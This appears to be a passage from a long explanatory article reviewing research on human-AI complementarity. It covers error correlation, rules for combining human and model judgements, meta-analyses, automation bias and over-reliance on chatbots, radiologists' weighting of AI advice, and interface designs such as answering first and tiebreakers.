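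A stronger AI makes complementarity harder because it is right in more of its disagreements with a clinician. If she holds to her own view as often as before, she will be wrong more often.

The two explanations imply different remedies. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing people down, for instance by having them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. All seven studies already did this, and it may be one reason clinicians stuck to their first answer. In these four studies, clinicians mainly needed to accept more of the AI's advice.

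Seven studies are not enough to show how people's reliance changes as AI improves. All four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one, so the effect of the AI's strength can't be fully separated from the effect of its being real or simulated. The failure in the study of inflammatory lesions was also very narrow, with clinicians giving 3,599 correct final answers and the AI giving 3,620.

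### Shared mistakes

A person can correct the AI only on cases that she gets right and it gets wrong. How many of these there are depends on how far their mistakes coincide, which researchers measure as error correlation. The correlation is 0 if the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the AI gets wrong, and 1 if the two always fail together. If *a* and *b* are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation, then

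share of cases both get wrong = *ab* + *ρ* √( *a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*) )

Suppose a person and an AI system are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0, both are wrong on 4 per cent of cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would be right 96 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.6 that figure falls to 86.4 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 it is 80 per cent, the same as for either alone.

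Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter benchmark for complementarity, which is the accuracy achieved by picking the better of the human and AI answers in every case. Nobody who only chooses between the two answers can beat it. Numerical estimates can also be averaged, and the average can be more accurate than either estimate. If an officer values a house at £180,000, the model values it at £220,000 and it sells for £200,000, the average equals the sale price.

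*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of how far the errors of people and AI are correlated. It covered 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each. The human answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time and the AI's answer 65.3 per cent. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0 per cent. The errors of people and AI had a moderate correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two different AI models, so a person added more new information than a second model did.

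Hardly any of this potential gain materialised. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the two answers. On average, even the best method in each set-up did 0.3 percentage points worse than the better source alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, but combining the answers raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to prefer the person's answer.

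Advice can also make people's mistakes more like the AI's. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups correctly answered about 37 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with only about 21 per cent for groups who saw the AI's three best candidate answers.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) showed in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when human and AI errors are correlated above a certain level, no method that combines their answers using each side's confidence can beat the better of the two. Judges who make the same mistakes tend to disagree mainly on cases where both are close to guessing, so neither one's confidence helps.

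Guo and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Below the threshold, combining the answers improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The proof assumes that confidence follows a standard bell-curve model, and the simple formula for the threshold is exact only when both sides do little better than chance. A hospital couldn't use the formula to calculate its own threshold. The result also doesn't cover conversations in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at first.

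Low correlation between human and AI errors does not guarantee that combining their judgements will improve accuracy either. If errors on the knee scans had been unrelated, the radiologists and the AI would both have been wrong in about 73 cases. They were both wrong in 83, a correlation of about 0.04, and always choosing the better of their two answers would have been right 95 per cent of the time. In the colorectal study, the correlation was about 0.36 and the same perfect choice would have been right only 87 per cent of the time. The endoscopists therefore had much less room for complementarity, but they achieved it because they made better use of the AI's advice.

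*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can guarantee herself an improvement if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from her. The two errors in the house example cancelled out in this way.

Pooling several independent judgements looks more promising than asking one person to weigh advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes. Nobody in a mixed group has to decide whether to trust the AI. However, paying several doctors to diagnose every patient would be expensive, and loan officers usually work alone.

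### No rule is safe everywhere

A bank might prefer a fixed rule for combining the officer's estimate with the model's, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in all circumstances. In an invented example of what can go wrong, the officer and the model each estimate the chance that an applicant will repay.

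| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |

Suppose a loan officer and a model each estimate the chance that 125 applicants will repay, and both are perfectly calibrated. The officer gives 100 applicants a 0.9 chance, and 90 of them repay. She gives the other 25 a 0.2 chance, and 5 of them repay. The same figures hold for the model, but the two disagree on 20 applicants, none of whom repays. If either decides alone and lends whenever the estimate is above 0.5, 110 of the 125 decisions are right. If the bank instead follows whichever is more confident, it lends to all 20 of the disputed applicants, because 0.9 is further from 0.5 than 0.2 is. Only 100 decisions are then right, 10 fewer than either would get right alone. Averaging the two estimates gives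 0.55 for the disputed applicants, so the bank would still lend to them.

According to the theorem, any fixed rule will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The officer's 0.9 is reliable across all the applicants she gives it to, but not across the few of them to whom the model gives 0.2.

This result assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer, both kinds of error count equally, and the rule uses only the two calibrated estimates. It also assumes that nobody knows beforehand whether the errors are independent, or has records of how the two sets of estimates relate to outcomes. The result concerns what a rule can guarantee, so averaging may still work well at many banks.

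Records of past cases can help settle disagreements between the human and the AI. A bank with the table above would see that none of the applicants on whom the two disagreed had repaid, and would refuse such applicants. It would then get 120 of the 125 decisions right, more than either would alone. Learning to defer also relies on records of both human and AI judgements on the same cases.

Peng and colleagues also allow an exception for certainty. The bank can safely let the officer overrule the model when she is certain it is wrong, and let the model decide otherwise, provided that she is always right when she is certain. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg rule. The guarantee doesn't hold if she is only 95 per cent sure, because she may be right far less often than that in cases where the model disagrees with her.

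### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 marks.

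People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One research team found this contrast between two tasks, using the same design and pool of participants for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. That is plausible, though the baseline is also harder to beat when it is a strong AI. In *Human learning is an understudied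 but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the overall picture is too gloomy, because few of the experiments told participants whether their answers were right.

Nearly all of that evidence predates the wide use of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

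The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. Without that test, the other results can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI. The two averages also come from different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

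Results also varied widely. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, was 93 per cent for the comparison with people alone and 94 per cent for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own result will be near the average. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and because review takes time, many of the experiments must have used AI models much weaker than those available by late 2026.

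Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This makes sense, since a person who doesn't check the AI's work can't wrongly override it. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. Only three experiments in their 2024 review assigned separate subtasks in advance. In most of the experiments, people checked a complete answer from the AI, as they do in many workplaces.

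### Two cases in which people added something

People have improved on AI at ordering stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom experiment played a game based on real sales of fashion products. In each period they decided how much to order, without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

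| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning scored about 10 per cent more than the model did alone. They seem to have helped most when the model made mistakes they could recognise, such as failing to detect that an order had been lost. People who could only give general guidance every four periods didn't improve on the model, so being able to correct a particular order apparently mattered.

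An average gain like this can arise even if nobody using the AI beats both the AI's score and their own score without it. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, half the people score 0.4 alone and the other half score 0.6. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, people's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.55. This beats both the AI and the average person working alone, even though the weaker half only match the AI and the stronger half score the same as before.

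Baek and colleagues found a way to rule this out for many participants. If 70 per cent of people with AI beat a score that the AI alone doesn't reach, and only 20 per cent of people without AI do, then at least 50 per cent must have scored higher with AI than either they or the AI would have alone. Using this kind of reasoning, they estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants benefited, depending on the product.

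The experiment has two important limits. Everyone had at least the standard algorithm's advice, so it didn't measure how people perform unaided. The study used fast, cheap language models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might have detected the lost orders itself.

Conversing with an AI may improve accuracy more than receiving its advice does. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, they answered 55.5 per cent correctly. They then worked with either GPT-4o, which scored 71 per cent alone, or a weaker model, which scored 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o improved people's results by 24 percentage points and the weaker model by 16. People working with GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-4o alone.

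People working with the AI improved even on questions that it couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. This doesn't prove that they supplied the missing knowledge. A model that fails a question at first may get it right when somebody asks again or breaks it into steps, and better prompting might achieve the same result without a person. By contrast, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to 1,621 people who could see an AI's recommendation but not reply to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

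### Adding to a stronger AI

As with the loan officer's reversals, correcting the AI gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If a person is right on 76 per cent of cases, as the radiologists were at first, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, then for every 1,000 cases the two would disagree as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Share of disagreements in which the person is right |
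|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 152 | 192 | 44% |
| 95% | 38 | 228 | 14% |
| 99% | 8 | 238 | 3% |

If she handled disagreements as the radiologists did, improving the AI's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent would raise their combined accuracy only from about 78 to 79 per cent, because she would reject most of the AI's additional right answers. Real people would probably learn to trust a better AI more, but if they trusted it completely, they would correct none of its mistakes.

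Additional information would never make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes the harm AI advice can do to how real people combine it with what they already know. They often count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and a test result raises that to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI bases its estimate on the same test and also reports 80 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI's report as independent confirmation multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94 per cent sure, although she has learned nothing new.

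The effect of better AI then depends on how much of its information the person already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps her, and the combination is best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her less accurate, and she benefits only once it improves. With a great deal of overlap, double counting does so much harm that the combination is never best, and the bank should switch directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option if people don't get better at using it. This is a mathematical model, not a forecast, and Amin and colleagues conclude that learning to use AI well would delay the point at which the AI does better alone.

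Combining a person's judgement with a strong AI's improves accuracy mostly when the person has information the AI lacks. A loan officer who rereads the application form has nearly the same information as the model and will mostly add noise. She can help more by phoning the applicant or finding out that the applicant's employer has closed. Even then, the bank might make more accurate decisions by entering the new fact into the model than by letting her decide how much weight to give it. If the same kind of fact is missing for many applicants, the bank can add a question about it to the form, so that she no longer has to find it herself.

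## Why people follow bad advice and reject good advice

In four of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians rejected correct advice about eight times as often as they accepted wrong advice. In other experiments, people did the opposite and copied wrong answers that they could have caught with a little checking. Psychologists have documented both tendencies, along with others that lead people to choose which advice to follow for bad reasons.

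### Tendencies that pull in different directions

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its recommendation although other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer failed to report, and followed recommendations that contradicted completely reliable instruments. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants who had no computer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure worsen automation bias, while being accountable to others for a decision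 reduces it.

People also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people whether their pay should depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) contrast this with later work on "algorithm appreciation", which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes may explain part of the difference.

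People also stick to their own first answer, a form of anchoring. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Some had to record a provisional reading of each X-ray before they saw the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Recording a reading first made the radiologists agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

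Finally, people may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. Researchers tested for it in three experiments on public-sector decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the experiment showed no automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

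The third experiment found no selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. With one positive and one negative result, it is unclear how common selective adherence is. If a bank's officers followed a model selectively, the bank's overall override rate could look reasonable even though they accepted the model's mistakes about one group and corrected its mistakes about another.

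### Asking a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, on how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. Participants answered seven questions that each tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

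Participants with access to AI could ask GPT-4o about each question as much as they liked, or ignore it, before typing in their own final answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly explained each answer and sounded confident even when it was wrong.

The first experiment was in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI. The third was online, and some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of questions participants answered correctly.

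| Experiment | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

These figures include questions that participants answered without consulting the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't consult it, its wrong answers must have lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points among those who did.

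Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Confidence among those with access did not fall significantly as they were exposed to more wrong answers.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy among people working without AI from 47 to 33 per cent. When the chatbot was right, people who consulted it at least twice were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without the limit. When it was wrong, they were right 12 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the limit. Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more often, but it seems to have left them less able to correct its mistakes.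 Some of the lost accuracy, however, came from people who ran out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

Payment and feedback made people considerably better at telling a chatbot's good advice from bad. Participants who received feedback, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among people who received neither. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not just become more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both.

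These results are less bleak than the term "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong on about half the questions, yet people with access to it scored about 51 per cent on average, compared with 46 per cent for those without it. On these figures, access would lower scores only if the chatbot were right on fewer than about 36 per cent of questions, assuming people treated it the same way. When people were given payment and feedback, the average benefit disappeared because they did much better unaided. They scored 63 per cent with the chatbot and 64 per cent without it.

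The 80 per cent acceptance rate also overstates the chatbot's influence, since its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having followed it. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 31 per cent is better evidence of harm, because it compares people with and without AI.

Trusting the chatbot was also reasonable, given what participants were likely to know. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reprints results from 2023 in which GPT-4 correctly answered 96 per cent of 150 questions of this type, while people correctly answered 38 per cent. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their experiments recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning, so they can't distinguish people who stopped thinking from people who thought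 briefly and decided that the chatbot was probably right.

Many participants also made the opposite mistake of not using good advice. When the chatbot was set to be right, anyone could have answered correctly by asking it and copying the reply, but people asked it on only 54 per cent of those questions and answered 71 per cent of them correctly.

### Counting the same X-ray twice

The best evidence on how experts weigh a model's advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI system that used only the X-ray, or both. The researchers scored each estimate against the average opinion of five experienced chest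 radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

The average hides two effects that cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. The model uses odds, so a probability of 30 per cent becomes odds of 3 to 7. With the weights that fitted the data best, it is

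log(odds after advice) = 0.88 × log(own odds before advice) + 0.26 × log(AI's odds ÷ odds for an average patient)

If the two sources of evidence were independent, both weights should be 1. The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists relied far too little on the AI's evidence, which the researchers call automation neglect. The formula also has no term for overlap between the two sources, yet it fitted better than versions that did. This suggests that radiologists double-counted what they and the AI had both seen in the image, the mistake that Amin and colleagues describe.

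An invented example shows how these two errors work together. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray and puts the probability that he has the condition at 30 per cent. She then sees the AI's estimate.

| AI's estimate | Overlap with her evidence | Correct estimate | Estimate under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | complete | 30% | 40% |
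| 1% | none | 4% | 20% |

In the first row, the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and nothing else, so she should stay at 30 per cent. But because 30 per cent is well above the average patient's 10 per cent, she raises her estimate. If she gave both sources full weight, she would reach 62 per cent. The low weight she gives the AI limits the error, and she ends up at 40 per cent.

In the second row, the AI has picked up details she missed, and its evidence is independent of hers. Her estimate should fall to 4 per cent, but she lowers it only to 20.

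Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that this error alone cannot make people's decisions worse than they would be without AI, provided they weigh their own evidence correctly. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move her estimate in the wrong direction. This happened when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent. The radiologists raised their estimates on average, when the best use of their own evidence and the AI's advice would have lowered them.

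The researchers also sorted the readings by the predicted effect of double counting. In about a quarter of them, the theory predicted that the radiologist would move in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 22.5 per cent, it predicted that she would move in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the error by 0.042. In the remaining half, the theory made no firm prediction, and the error rose by 0.032. These changes nearly cancel, which explains why the average error did not improve.

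The weights describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied a lot, and about 48 per cent became more accurate with AI. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The AI was an academic system from 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a much more accurate one. It also gave probabilities without reasons. Radiologists might see the overlap more easily if a system showed which shadow its probability was based on.

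### Does having a first answer make the difference?

The chatbot's users seem to trust advice too much, and the radiologists too little. A plausible explanation is that people follow advice too much when they have no answer of their own, and too little when they have committed to one. Someone can ask the chatbot about a puzzle before thinking about it, whereas a radiologist looks at the image and forms an opinion.

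Some evidence fits this account. The veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had to record a reading first, and that experiment varied the order of work but kept the type of task the same. In all seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI helped radiologists when they were uncertain without it, but made them less accurate when they were confident that nothing was wrong.

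But the chest X-ray experiment also contains evidence against the simplest version of the account. In one of its three designs, 35 radiologists read each case without AI and then again with it, so they had an earlier answer. In the largest, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice, so when the AI's estimate appeared they had recorded no answer that they might want to defend. The AI did not improve accuracy in this design either. An analysis of only the first condition each radiologist encountered, when all the patients were new to them, gave statistically indistinguishable results.

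People can therefore make poor use of advice without first recording their own answer. The account could still be right if what matters is having a view, since an expert may form one within seconds of seeing an image, even if nobody asks her to write it down. That is harder to test, because researchers can control when people record an answer but not when they form one. The researchers also estimated the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 only from the two designs in which each radiologist read the same cases with and without AI, so the weights don't directly show that radiologists who read each case only once gave the AI equally little weight.

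The two experiments also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of answering before seeing the advice. One tested members of the public on puzzles, and the other tested professionals on their daily work. The chatbot offered an argument to people who asked for it, while the radiologists were always shown a percentage. Any of these differences could explain why one group seemed more trusting. A better test would give experts and non-experts the same advice on the same cases, and randomly choose who must answer before seeing it. *Who Goes First?* did something close to this, but with only 19 people from one profession.

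A bank can reasonably assume that a loan officer who writes down her own estimate before seeing the model's will probably catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct advice. Whether this improves decisions depends on whether her office more often follows bad advice or rejects good advice. The bank can measure this from its own records before changing how it presents advice.

### When following advice counts as a mistake

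Researchers need to know how much trust in AI would be right before they can say that people trust it too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that most experiments leave this undefined. Their test is whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. If not, the experiment can't show that real participants were biased.

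One of their examples is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed. Participants know that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one.

That omission matters because whether people should follow the AI depends on how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80 per cent and people should not book. If one flight in ten is delayed, the chance is 31 per cent and people should ignore the warning and book. A participant who books may therefore look averse to algorithms, and one who doesn't may look too trusting, when they have only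 made different guesses about how often flights are delayed.

Scoring people by what happened afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided well, even if it stays dry. Hullman and colleagues propose comparing people's choices with the best choices available given the information they had, using a scoring rule that participants knew about.

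A review of 46 published studies of decisions made with AI found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every version of the experiment, and another 3 did so in some versions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants, so someone who did her best to earn money could still look like a poor decision-maker.

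Experiments that fail the test can still be informative. If researchers randomly give some people access to an AI and those people do better than those without it, the AI caused the improvement. The objection applies only to the further claim that people handled the advice irrationally.

Shaw and Nave's main result holds despite this objection, because random assignment shows that the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy. Participants could also have worked out the answers from the questions alone. But thinking takes effort, and whether checking was worthwhile depended on how often the chatbot was wrong, which participants could not know beforehand. Without payment, they also had little to gain from checking. It is therefore debatable whether accepting the chatbot's answers was a bias or a sensible way to save effort. The case for bias is stronger for people who received payment and feedback,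 though seven questions gave them little chance to learn how reliable the chatbot was.

Agarwal and colleagues did more to inform their participants. They explained how the AI had performed in earlier research, said that it used only the X-ray, and showed its output for 50 example patients. They also asked questions to check that the radiologists had understood. Even so, a radiologist would find it hard to learn from this how much the AI's evidence overlapped with her own. The researchers take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

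A hospital can see, without knowing why, that using the AI in this way didn't make its radiologists more accurate, but it needs to know why before deciding what to change. If the radiologists have the wrong idea of the AI, they might improve if the hospital showed them cases where it detected the same things they did and cases where it detected something else. If they understand the overlap and still can't adjust for it, more information won't help, and the hospital would do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would be the best choice for most patients if radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment.

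## Ways of presenting AI advice that keep people thinking

A hospital that wants radiologists and AI to work on the same image can change when the advice appears, what comes with it and how the system behaves in conversation. It is fairly easy to make people follow advice more or less often. Complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, also requires people to tell good advice from bad, and few designs have reliably improved this ability.

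### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test of them with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

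Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Arrangement | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
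| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes but barely changed their overall accuracy. The AI's advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that when the advice was right, people answered about 67 per cent of questions correctly with forcing and 72 per cent without it. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than roughly one question in five. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

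The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait for the AI's output or click a button to see it. Later research has done little to settle which design works best. Of the 370 results in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Berger and colleagues count 114 in which people answered before seeing the AI's output, but only 8 in which they had to wait for it and 8 in which they could ask for it.

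Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed advice immediately, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the design users say they prefer may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

Forcing designs don't always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

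The order in which people see advice can affect how much it influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people a product description, followed by customer reviews and an AI summary in either order. The summary swayed people more if they saw it first, while the reviews had a similar effect in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. Opinions about a product such as a dog leash have no right answer, so this experiment can't show which order leads to better decisions.

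A trial with 70 American doctors gives little support to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had the doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after consulting the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

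Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first also added about a minute and a half to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures), so it made few mistakes for doctors to catch by answering independently first.

### Keeping the two answers apart

A person who answers before seeing the AI's advice still has to choose between her own view and the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement that removes this choice. A person and an AI system judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

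The researchers compared this with ordinary advice on ten sets of data, which included skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It did better because of how it settled disagreements:

| When person and AI disagree | Advised person is right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
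| AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreaker was worse than advised people at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but disagreements in which the AI was wrong were less common. In every 100 cases, the tiebreaker settles about 21 disagreements correctly, compared with between 17 and 18 for the advised person.

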